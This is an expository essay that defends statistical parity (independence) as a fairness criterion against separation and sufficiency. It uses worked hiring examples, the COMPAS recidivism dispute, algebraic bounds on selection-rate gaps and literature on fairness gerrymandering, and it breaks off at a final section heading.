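# The case for independence (statistical parity) as a measure of fairness

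## What do independence, separation and sufficiency each compare?

Independence is a criterion for judging whether decisions are fair to different social groups. It requires that a desirable decision, such as a job offer, a loan or a university place, go to every group at the same rate. For example, an employer that hires 20% of the men who apply must also hire 20% of the women who apply. Researchers also call it statistical parity or demographic parity, and they apply it mostly to decisions based on predictions. Two other criteria, separation and sufficiency, compare the groups differently, and some computer scientists argue that independence is not a suitable measure of fairness. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined their arguments and found the case against independence rather weak. Much of this disagreement depends on what each criterion compares.

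### Decisions made from predictions

An employer wants to hire the applicants who will do the job well, but cannot know in advance who they are. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe how companies usually use CVs, motivation letters and interviews to predict who will perform best, and hire accordingly. Banks similarly predict repayment from credit histories, and universities predict success in a degree from school grades and test scores. Some of these predictions are wrong, so a bank sometimes lends to a person who does not repay.

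Group fairness concerns systematic patterns that disadvantage one group relative to another (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021, *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*), not scattered mistakes. Because a single decision can't reveal such a pattern, researchers average over the members of each group and compare the averages. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe an example in their survey, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. St George's Hospital Medical School screened applicants with a program built on records of earlier screening by hand. The earlier screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native English speakers made more often, and the program ended up linking race and birthplace to a lower chance of acceptance.

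Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, use three letters for the parts of such a decision. In hiring they stand for the following:

- A is the group to which an applicant belongs, for instance a gender or an ethnic group.
- Y is the outcome that the employer tries to predict. Y = 1 means that the applicant would do the job well, and Y = 0 that the applicant would not. "Qualified" is short for Y = 1 below.
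- D is the decision. D = 1 is a job offer, the favourable decision, and D = 0 is a rejection.

The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of applicants from group a who are qualified, where the upright bar means "given" or "among". The selection rate, P(D = 1 | A = a), is the share of applicants from group a who get an offer. Once people have applied, the employer's decisions affect the selection rate but not the base rate.

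The choice of groups affects which harms a fairness measure can reveal. Hertweck and Heitz point out that comparing women with men cannot reveal unfair treatment of non-binary people, and that checking separately by gender and by race can miss a harm that falls on black women in particular.

### The criteria and their error rates

Each criterion is a statement that two variables are statistically independent (written ⊥), which means that knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of the other.

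Independence is the statement D ⊥ A. Knowing an applicant's group gives no information about whether that applicant got an offer. With a yes-or-no decision and two groups, a and b, this comes down to one equation between selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Independence compares the shares of each group that receive a positive decision, counting everyone who applied and ignoring Y. Hertweck and Heitz stress that it requires equal shares, not equal numbers. If 1,000 women and 100 men apply, an employer that hires 100 women and 10 men satisfies it. A looser version, conditional statistical parity, compares only applicants who are alike in some attribute that counts as a legitimate ground for the decision, such as credit history for a loan.

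Separation is the statement D ⊥ A | Y. Here the bar restricts the comparison to people with the same outcome: qualified applicants from one group against qualified applicants from the other, and unqualified against unqualified. Within each of these comparisons, group membership must make no difference to the chance of an offer. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the criterion under the name equalized odds. In the yes-or-no case it consists of two equations:

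P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation compares groups' true positive rates, the share of qualified applicants who get an offer. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the employer wrongly rejects. The lower equation compares false positive rates, the share of unqualified applicants who get an offer, and the true negative rate is the share of unqualified applicants who don't. Each pair of rates adds up to one, so groups with equal true positive rates also have equal false negative rates, and likewise for the other pair. Separation therefore means equal error rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for qualified applicants.

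Sufficiency is the statement Y ⊥ A | D. It swaps the places of outcome and decision. The comparison now runs between people who received the same decision, and the question is how many of them are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = b)

The positive predictive value is the share of hired people who are qualified, and the false omission rate is the share of rejected people who are qualified. When both are equal across groups, an offer is equally good evidence that a person is qualified whichever group they come from, and a rejection is equally good evidence that they are not. The positive predictive value is easy to confuse with the true positive rate because both count the qualified people who were hired, but the first divides that count by the number hired and the second by the number qualified.

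In practice a program often produces a score, and everyone who scores above a cut-off gets an offer. Mitchell and colleagues also state the criteria for scores, replacing D with the score. For scores, sufficiency is closely related to calibration within groups. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out to be qualified.

### Three ways to hire from the same applicants

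Suppose 100 people from group a and 100 from group b apply for jobs. In group a 60 are qualified, and in group b 30 are, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose also that the outcome is known for every applicant, including those the employer rejects, so every rate can be calculated exactly.

An employer with a perfect predictor hires exactly the qualified applicants, 60 from group a and 30 from group b.

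An employer who follows the equal-rate rule hires the top 45 applicants from each group. If the employer ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one, all 45 offers in group a go to qualified applicants, and 15 qualified applicants get no offer. In group b, all 30 qualified applicants get offers, and the other 15 offers go to unqualified applicants. The total is 90 hires, the same as with the perfect predictor.

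Under the equal-error rule, the employer's predictions are imperfect, but equally so for both groups. The employer hires 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group. In group a, that means hiring 48 of the 60 qualified applicants and 8 of the 40 unqualified, for a total of 56. In group b, it means hiring 24 of the 30 qualified and 14 of the 70 unqualified, for a total of 38.

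| Rule | Group | Hired (of whom qualified) | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | False omission rate | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | a | 60 (60) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Separation, sufficiency |
| | b | 30 (30) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | |
| Equal-rate rule | a | 45 (45) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | Independence |
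| | b | 45 (30) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.00 | |
| Equal-error rule | a | 56 (48) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | Separation |
| | b | 38 (24) | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 | |

With the perfect predictor, each group's selection rate equals its base rate, so the selection rates differ by 30 percentage points and independence fails. Separation and sufficiency both hold because every decision matches the outcome.

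Under the equal-rate rule, by contrast, the two groups have equal selection rates but differ on the other four rates. A qualified applicant has a 75% chance of an offer in group a and a 100% chance in group b. Everyone hired from group a is qualified, compared with two thirds of those hired from group b.

Under the equal-error rule, an applicant's chance of being hired depends on whether they are qualified, not on their group. The selection rates still differ by 18 percentage points. The predictive values also differ, with 48 of the 56 people hired from group a being qualified but only 24 of the 38 from group b, because the same false positive rate produces more wrong offers in a group with more unqualified applicants. Rejected applicants are more likely to be qualified in group a (12 of 44) than in group b (6 of 62).

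A rule can also meet sufficiency alone. For example, an employer might hire 80 of 100 applicants from group a, including all 60 who are qualified, and 40 of 100 from group b, including all 30 who are qualified. In each group, three quarters of the people hired are qualified and none of those rejected are. The rule fails independence because the selection rates are 0.8 and 0.4. It fails separation because half of the unqualified applicants in group a get an offer, against one in seven in group b. When base rates differ, as they do here, no rule can meet all three criteria.

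### Where the three criteria come from

Mitchell and colleagues note that since the 1960s psychometricians, who study mental and educational tests, have examined the fairness of tests as predictors of performance at school or work. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi call independence particularly influential in the early literature on algorithmic fairness. Personnel work already used a looser version of the same comparison, the American four-fifths rule. When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in 2016, they noted that demographic parity appeared in numerous papers.

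That same year, a dispute over criminal justice drew attention to error rates and predictive values. COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with new arrests over the following two years. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Unlike in hiring, a value of 1 is undesirable here. D = 1 means a label of higher risk, and Y = 1 means a new offence. A false positive is a defendant whom the program labelled higher risk but who did not reoffend.

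ProPublica published the counts behind its error rates, and the base rates, the share labelled higher risk and the false omission rates follow from them by simple division:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
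| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data processing error that raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%; a simple correction lowers it to 36.2%. The error also distorts the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its main finding.

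ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk, which means COMPAS violated separation. Northpointe replied that equal true and false positive rates were the wrong test for a risk scale. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the company proposed comparing positive predictive values and false omission rates instead, which together make up sufficiency. The groups' positive predictive values were close, at 63% and 59%. Researchers had already checked COMPAS for predictive bias, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) reports that the initial findings suggested bias by gender but not by race, so ProPublica's result seemed to contradict them. Both sides measured correctly, but they measured different things. Neither argued about the share of each group labeled higher-risk,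 59% against 35%, which is what independence compares. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi credit this debate with drawing more attention to separation and sufficiency.

The number of proposed measures kept growing, and Hertweck and Heitz mention one auditing toolkit that advertises more than 71. The threefold classification comes from *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), a textbook that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan released online in parts over several years. They argue that the dozens of criteria in the literature reduce to essentially three, according to whether they equalise acceptance rates, error rates, or the frequency of the outcome among people with the same score. Mitchell and colleagues were already citing the unfinished book in 2020. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) adopts the classification on the grounds that most group measures are equivalent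 to one of the three. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) also uses it, and for independence cites a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, one of the two papers whose arguments against independence Räz set out to answer.

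## What does independence measure that the other two leave out?

The central argument for independence is that a gap in selection rates, like the one that both sides passed over in the COMPAS dispute, matters to fairness, and that of the three criteria only independence measures it. In steps:

1. Separation and sufficiency both compare decisions with outcomes.
2. A perfect predictor therefore satisfies both, whatever the base rates are.
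3. So neither criterion sets a fixed limit on how unequally a rule distributes favourable decisions between groups.
4. How a rule distributes favourable decisions between groups matters to fairness.
5. Of the three criteria, only independence measures that distribution.
6. So independence measures something that matters to fairness and that separation and sufficiency leave out.

Step 4 is a moral claim. The other premises follow from the definitions, although steps 3 and 5 need some refinement.

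### Decisions, outcomes and the perfect predictor

Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, treat the use of the outcome Y as the crucial difference between independence and the other two criteria. Anyone with a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions can calculate selection rates. Separation and sufficiency also require Y, which is often missing or unreliable. A bank learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. It can calculate what share of its borrowers repaid, which is one part of sufficiency, but it can't calculate the true positive rate, because it doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. In other datasets, Y is a loan officer's earlier decision rather than repayment, so separation and sufficiency compare new decisions with judgments that may be prejudiced.

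Step 2 underlies a distinction that *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) credits to Räz. Separation and sufficiency are "conservative" measures because a perfect predictor meets them automatically. Independence is "non-conservative" because a perfect predictor generally fails it, so enforcing it means changing the status quo. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still uses the label. Räz also argues that independence "plays a distinctive role in considerations of fairness". The contrast is one reason to believe this, since a rule that predicts perfectly satisfies the conservative measures however large the existing gap between the groups is.

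Better predictions can move a rule further from both separation and sufficiency, as Hertweck and Räz point out in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2022). If the employer who follows the equal-error rule adopts a new test that makes the predictions perfect for group a and changes nothing for group b, accuracy rises but separation fails.

### How large a gap each criterion allows

A little algebra gives the size of the gap in selection rates under each criterion. Write s for a group's selection rate, p for its base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Every person hired is either qualified or unqualified, so in each group

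s = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Under separation, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting group b's equation from group a's cancels the FPR that stands alone:

s(a) − s(b) = (TPR − FPR) × (p(a) − p(b))

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. Under separation, the gap in selection rates is therefore never larger than the gap in base rates.

For sufficiency, count the qualified people instead. Write PPV for the positive predictive value and FOR for the false omission rate, the shares of hired and rejected people who are qualified. Then

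p = PPV × s + FOR × (1 − s) = FOR + (PPV − FOR) × s

Under sufficiency, PPV and FOR are the same for both groups. Subtracting again, and dividing by PPV − FOR, gives

s(a) − s(b) = (p(a) − p(b)) ÷ (PPV − FOR)

Under sufficiency, the gap in selection rates is at least as large as the gap in base rates, because dividing the base-rate gap by a number no larger than 1 cannot shrink it.

The equal-error rule has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the first identity gives a hiring-rate gap of 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points. If the employer instead meets sufficiency, with a predictive value of 0.8 and a false omission rate of 0.2, it hires about 67% of group a and 17% of group b, a gap of 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 points.

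In the second case, if 300 people apply from each group, 180 are qualified in group a and 90 in group b. The employer hires 200 people from group a, of whom 160 are qualified, and 50 from group b, of whom 40 are qualified. In both groups, 80% of the people hired and 20% of the people rejected are qualified. But a qualified applicant has an 89% chance of an offer in group a and a 44% chance in group b.

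The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of rates. Each pair stands for the true and false positive rates in the separation column, and for the predictive value and the false omission rate in the sufficiency column.

| Pair of rates, equal in both groups | Selection rates under separation (a, b) | Gap | Selection rates under sufficiency (a, b) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 60%, 30% | 30 points | 60%, 30% | 30 points |
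| 0.90 and 0.10 | 58%, 34% | 24 points | 62.5%, 25% | 37.5 points |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 56%, 38% | 18 points | 67%, 17% | 50 points |
| 0.65 and 0.25 | 49%, 37% | 12 points | 87.5%, 12.5% | 75 points |

With perfect prediction, the gap in selection rates between groups equals the gap in base rates under both separation and sufficiency. As decisions become less informative about who is qualified, the selection gap shrinks under separation and grows under sufficiency. Step 3 needs refining because separation does limit the selection gap, but only to the size of the base-rate gap. With base rates of 95% and 5%, it would allow a gap of 90 points. Sufficiency requires a selection gap at least as large as the base-rate gap and sets no maximum below 100 points.

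A decomposition by Hertweck and Räz leads to the same pattern and also covers scores. It uses mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and which is zero when the two are independent. With R for the prediction, the left-hand sides below measure how far a rule departs from separation and from sufficiency:

Separation: I(R; A | Y) = −I(Y; R) + I(Y; R | A) + I(A; R)

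Sufficiency: I(Y; A | R) = −I(Y; R) + I(Y; R | A) + I(A; Y)

Only the final terms differ. The final term is I(A; R), the departure from independence, for separation and I(A; Y) for sufficiency. Hertweck and Räz call I(A; Y) the legacy term because it depends on the existing state of the world and changing the predictions cannot alter it. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves I(A; R) − I(A; Y). None of the departures can be negative, so a rule that meets separation departs from independence by at most the legacy term, and a rule that meets sufficiency departs by at least that much. In the example, with groups of equal size, the legacy term is 0.067 bits. The departure from independence is 0.024 bits under separation at 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.196 bits under sufficiency at the same rates.

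The decomposition also qualifies step 5, since the departure from independence is one component of the departure from separation. But the other components can cancel it out. For the perfect predictor, the three terms are −0.993, 0.926 and 0.067 bits, which add up to zero. An auditor who saw only that total could not tell that one group gets offers at twice the rate of the other.

### Why the criteria exclude one another

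Independence requires a gap of zero, so the two identities show when it can hold together with each of the others.

Under separation, the gap in selection rates between groups is zero only if the base rates are equal or the true positive rate (TPR) equals the false positive rate (FPR). When TPR equals FPR, qualified applicants have no better chance than unqualified ones, as when the employer hires by lottery or hires everyone. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, consider a university that admits students by random number generator. They call this unbiased and non-discriminatory, but unfair because it is arbitrary and unaccountable.

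Under sufficiency, the gap in hiring rates equals the gap in base rates divided by a number no larger than 1, so it is zero only if the base rates are equal. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance equalizes hiring rates but violates sufficiency, because 60% of the people hired from group a are qualified, compared with 30% of those hired from group b.

Separation and sufficiency also conflict with each other. If both hold and the base rates differ, the two expressions for the gap must be equal, which means that (TPR − FPR) × (PPV − FOR) = 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must equal 1 and the predictor must be perfect. (Both could also equal −1, for a rule that is wrong about every single person.)

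Castelnovo and colleagues state the same three incompatibilities in more general form. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) counts such conflicts among the most important foundational results in the field, because they mean that no single measure is perfect and practitioners have to choose between ethical trade-offs. The conflicts also show that independence is not redundant. When base rates differ, an employer who works towards either of the other criteria will not get equal selection rates as a by-product, unless the decisions are unrelated to who is qualified.

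These results apply to exact equality, not to partial improvement. Hertweck and Räz trained predictors on three standard datasets, adding a penalty for departing from one criterion at a time. Penalising departures from independence also brought the predictors closer to separation, and vice versa, which is consistent with the term the two measures share. Penalising departures from sufficiency did not bring predictors closer to separation.

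### When decisions widen a gap

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use the gap in selection rates to compare the criteria. They distinguish the recorded outcome from what they call the construct, the attribute that matters for the decision. A university wants students who will succeed, for example, but it may record only whether they graduate within six years. A rule shows disparity amplification if its gap in selection rates is larger than the gap between the groups in the construct.

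If the records are accurate, the first identity implies that a rule satisfying separation does not amplify a disparity, and Yeom and Tschantz prove a version for outcomes with more than two values. This no longer holds when the records are distorted. For example, if 45% of each group is actually qualified but a biased test records 60% and 30%, a rule that satisfies separation according to the test can have a gap of up to 30 points, even though the groups do not differ in the construct. Independence always prevents amplification because its gap is zero, and it is the only way to do so when the groups are equal in the construct.

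Usually only part of the recorded gap in outcomes is real, so Yeom and Tschantz introduce a number α for the fraction that is. Their test requires the gap in selection rates to be no more than α times the recorded gap. When α = 0, the test is independence, and when α = 1, every rule that meets separation passes. An employer with an 18-point gap in selection rates and a 30-point gap in recorded outcomes passes only if at least 60% of the recorded gap is real. But the construct usually can't be observed, so someone has to assume a value for α.

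Sufficiency offers no such protection. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a rule can satisfy sufficiency, which they call predictive parity, with a gap as close to 100 points as one likes. Their proof uses a rule that selects people almost entirely by group. For example, suppose that 10,000 people apply from each group, that 60% of group a and 30% of group b are qualified, and that the employer hires 9,900 people from group a and 100 from group b. If 30 of the 100 people rejected from group a and 60 of the 100 people hired from group b are qualified, then in both groups, to the nearest percentage point, 60% of the people hired and 30% of the people rejected are qualified. But a qualified applicant has a 99.5% chance of an offer in group a and a 2% chance in group b.

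A rule can satisfy sufficiency and still discriminate, even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and an employer hires 90% of group a and 10% of group b by lot. In each group, half of the people hired and half of the people rejected are qualified, so the rule satisfies sufficiency exactly, although it plainly discriminates against group b. It violates both separation and independence.

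Calibration within groups keeps the gap in average scores equal to the gap in base rates, but Yeom and Tschantz show that applying a cut-off can produce a different gap in acceptance rates. In a numerical version of their example, half of each group is qualified. Everyone in group a gets a score of 0.50, while 98% of group b get 0.51 and the remaining 2%, all unqualified, get 0. The scores are calibrated and average 0.50 in both groups, yet a cut-off of 0.505 accepts 98% of group b and nobody from group a. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) distinguishes full independence, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, from a weaker form that requires only equal averages. The scores in this example meet only the weaker form.

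COMPAS shows a similar widening. On ProPublica's original counts, black and white defendants differed by 24 percentage points in the share labelled higher risk and by 12 points in recorded reoffending. The ratio between these gaps is uncertain because the counts contain a data processing error and arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that the police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. If so, the true gap in reoffending was probably smaller than the recorded one, and COMPAS amplified it by more than these figures suggest.

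### Does a gap matter in itself?

Where the records are accurate, separation already stops a rule from widening a gap between groups. In that case, only independence measures the gap that existed between applicants before the rule was applied, and step 4 has to hold for that gap too.

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives a counterexample. Suppose that gender affects how much people enjoy thrills, which in turn affects whether they go bungee jumping. A program that predicts interest in bungee jumping from thrill-seeking will make different predictions for men and women on average. These predictions are unfair by the standard of independence, even though gender makes no difference among people with the same taste for thrills. The paper concludes that complete independence leaves no room for justified differences. This is a good objection to requiring independence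 of every prediction. It is a weaker objection to step 4, which concerns goods that people in both groups want, because a person with no interest in bungee jumping loses little when a program predicts that.

Yeom and Tschantz give an example that is harder to dismiss. A model of physical strength that had to give men and women equal results could become too inaccurate to be useful. If a job really requires great strength, a gap in selection rates may be justified even though the job is a good that many people want. They allow a gap to the extent that the construct, in this case strength, explains it.

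An accurate explanation of a disparity does not always settle whether it is fair, because accurate data can reflect injustice. Castelnovo and colleagues ask why a bank should lend to men and women at equal rates if they repay at different rates. They then ask whether the bank should instead consider why the repayment rates differ and whether discrimination caused the difference. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about crime, arguing that even perfectly measured crime rates would reflect objectionable social structures, including the way a society defines crime.

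In each of two hypothetical towns, 100 people from group a and 100 from group b apply for jobs, and an employer with a perfect predictor hires the 90 who are qualified. In the first town, 60 of those hired come from group a and 30 from group b. In the second, 45 come from each. Error rates and predictive values are identical in the two towns, so separation and sufficiency cannot distinguish them. Anyone who thinks the towns may differ in fairness needs another measure, such as independence, which only the second town satisfies.

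Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, considers another measure, the ratio of positive predictions to actual positive outcomes in each group. For an employer, this is the number of offers divided by the number of qualified applicants. The ratio is 1 for both groups in both towns. Anyone who prefers independence to this ratio must deny that the number of qualified applicants is always the right baseline for comparing groups, and that denial is a moral position, not a statistical result.

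A critic can grant that the first town has a problem but deny that the employer's decisions are unfair, and instead blame schools, housing or something else that happened before anyone applied. Another critic might hold that gaps matter only as evidence of biased records or past injustice. Independence could still have a distinctive role on this second view, since anyone looking for that evidence has to compare selection rates. But the second view rejects the stronger claim that unequal distribution is unfair whatever its cause. The examples about crime and lending don't establish that claim, because in both of them the way the gap came about seems to be what is objectionable.

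The argument therefore does not prove that a gap in selection rates is always wrong. Even if independence measures something important, showing that a particular employer owes the groups equal rates requires a further moral reason, such as a history of injustice or an equal claim to the good. Measuring a gap is also different from forcing it to zero. Yeom and Tschantz use the measures as diagnostics and decline to offer an algorithm that removes disparity amplification, because it would treat only the symptom and could introduce other discrimination. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

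The same caution applies to the other criteria. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines the algorithm that Hardt and colleagues proposed for enforcing equal error rates. It finds that imposing a fairness measure this way often fails to produce the intended fair distribution and can harm the people it was meant to protect.

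## Can a rule satisfy independence and still choose unfairly within a group?

Equal selection rates determine how many people from each group receive a favourable decision, but not which people. An employer that must hire 45 of the 100 applicants from group b could take the best 45, a random 45, or 45 unqualified people, and independence would hold in every case. Two influential papers treat this freedom as a serious flaw.

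### Unfair rules with equal selection rates

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways a rule can keep selection rates equal and still treat individuals unfairly.

"Fairness Through Awareness" calls one way this can happen reduced utility. Suppose that one group's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented students towards finance, while the other group's does the reverse. An organisation that doesn't know this looks for talent among people with a background in economics. It hires equal shares of both groups, but hires the less talented people from the first. Hiding group membership from the organisation would not help, because the mistake comes from ignoring it.

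In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results can justify discriminating against the group later. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder variant in job interviews. Auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones, who might compete well with the better candidates from the majority. A decision-maker without malice could produce the same bad record by choosing members of the group at random.

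Subset targeting works because equal rates for whole groups don't guarantee equal rates for their parts. An advertiser might show an ad to equal shares of two groups, but choose people who are likely to be interested from the first and people who are very unlikely to be interested from the second. A click is then strong evidence that the person belongs to the first group. More troublingly, a company could turn away everyone with AIDS and still serve people with HIV at the same overall rate as everyone else, by turning away an equal share of HIV-negative customers.

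Hardt and colleagues similarly object that independence lets an employer accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They add that this can happen without any intention to discriminate, when there is little or no training data about one group.

### Insufficient or useless?

These examples show that equal selection rates do not guarantee fair treatment. A firm therefore can't answer a complaint of discrimination just by showing that it interviews each group at the same rate.

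But a measure that doesn't guarantee fairness can still detect some unfairness. The lottery that hires 90% of one group and 10% of another, equally qualified group satisfies sufficiency, but comparing selection rates exposes the unfairness. Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity insufficient "by itself" and credit it with some desirable features. Their examples are therefore a reason to use independence together with other measures. Rejecting independence altogether requires a further argument, such as the objection that it forbids perfectly accurate decisions.

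This defence shows only that the examples don't refute independence. It doesn't give a positive reason to care about selection rates, and it leaves open whether other measures have the same weakness.

### Gaming the other criteria

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, recalls the earlier paper on independence's point that separation and sufficiency can also be gamed. For example, the equal-error rule hires 24 of the 30 qualified applicants in group b. Suppose that a and b are ethnic groups and that these 30 applicants are 15 women and 15 men. If the employer hires all 15 women and only 9 of the men, the group's true positive rate is still 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. A qualified woman in group b is certain of an offer and a qualified man has a 60% chance, but comparing groups a and b does not reveal this difference.

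Sufficiency allows the same manoeuvre. Suppose an employer hires 40 people from group b, including all 30 who are qualified, so the positive predictive value is 0.75. If the ten unqualified hires are all women, then 15 of the 25 women hired are qualified, compared with all 15 of the men. An offer is then weaker evidence of being qualified for a woman than for a man, but the positive predictive value for the whole group is still 0.75.

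Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a starker example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, a rule accepts every black man and every white woman, but no black women or white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each gender. If qualifications are unrelated to race and gender, the rule also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute taken alone. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

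Kearns and colleagues propose checking many subgroups, including those defined by combinations of attributes. They can't include every possible subgroup, since any imperfect rule is unfair to the "group" of people it misjudged, so they check only subgroups that a reasonably simple formula can define. Even then the number of subgroups grows quickly, and they prove that finding a violation of either independence or equal false positive rates is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find violations, and they used these methods to train rules with roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

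The problem of subset targeting arises whenever someone compares averages over large groups, so it isn't specific to independence. The same remedy is available for each criterion.

### Careless selection in one group

The reply works less well against Hardt and colleagues' objection. In the running example, 60 of the 100 applicants from group a are qualified and 30 of the 100 from group b. The employer hires the best 45 from group a and chooses 45 from group b in one of three ways:

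| Selection | Qualified people among the 45 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, best 45 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Group b, best 45 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Group b, random 45 (average) | 13.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Group b, 45 unqualified people | 0 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The selection rate is 45% in every row, so independence can't tell the careful employer from the careless or the malicious one.

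If the employer chooses carefully in group a and at random in group b, separation fails, because random selection makes the true and false positive rates equal in group b, while careful selection makes them differ in group a. Sufficiency fails too. About 30% of both the hired and the rejected in group b are qualified, and the same can't be true in group a, where the base rate is 60%.

Independence is weaker than its rivals on this point. All group criteria can be gamed, but they differ in which unfair choices they allow.

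However, a violation of separation doesn't show that an employer chose carelessly, because the employer that hires the best 45 from each group violates it too. The two cases differ in the direction of the gap in true positive rates. Qualified applicants from group b are more likely to be hired than those from group a under careful selection, and less likely under random selection. An auditor therefore has to look at the rates themselves, not only at whether separation fails.

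### Selecting in order within each group

A more direct repair is to add a second requirement to independence, called within-group order, under which the employer selects better qualified people before less qualified ones inside each group. With a selection rate of 45%, the only possible selection, apart from ties, is the best 45 from each group. This excludes both the random 45 and the self-fulfilling prophecy.

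The repair works only if the employer knows who is better qualified. Suppose the employer's scores predict performance well in group a but are random in group b because the employer lacks data. Hiring the 45 highest scorers from group b is then no better than choosing at random, even though the employer has followed the order of the scores exactly. The organisation in the example of reduced utility has a related problem, because it ranks people by a sign of talent that means different things in the two groups. The order has to follow actual qualifications, and checking that it does requires data on outcomes.

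Hardt and colleagues claim that equalized odds has an advantage here. An employer bound by it can't be more accurate for the group it knows well than for the group it knows badly, so poor data about one group lowers its accuracy in both. It can recover that accuracy only by collecting better data. Under independence, an employer with poor data about group b still suffers from its bad hires there, but it can keep choosing well in group a.

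However, enforcing separation can lead to a lower scorer getting an offer while a higher scorer from the same group does not. The method of Hardt and colleagues gives each group its own cut-off, and for equalized odds the cut-offs may have to be partly random. Chance then decides which applicants in some band of scores get offers. Independence doesn't require this randomness, except to break ties, because moving a fixed cut-off up or down can produce any selection rate.

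*Reranking individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) examined how popular methods for reducing bias change the ranking of people within each group. Several methods reordered people, so that some members of the disadvantaged group lost a favourable decision while others gained one. The methods also changed how many people were selected overall. On a standard dataset for predicting income, in which 23.9% of people have the positive outcome, one method selected 0.5% of people and another 39.3%. When selection rates differ this much, comparing the accuracy of two methods reveals little about which selects the better people.

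Goethals and colleagues prove when reshuffling people within a group is justified. They compare a biased score with the fair probability that a person deserves the positive label. In their example, men and women with the same education are equally capable, but bias in the data makes each woman's score 10% lower than that of a man with the same education. With a single cut-off of 0.5, a man needs a fair probability of 0.5 to be selected, while a woman needs about 0.56. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 corrects the bias completely because the bias doesn't change the order among them.

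The theorem generalises this. Separate cut-offs can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if the biased score ranks people correctly within each group. If it does, there is no practical reason to reorder anyone. If the data are also biased within a group, for instance against women who took a career break, keeping the recorded order would preserve that bias.

### Similar treatment for similar people

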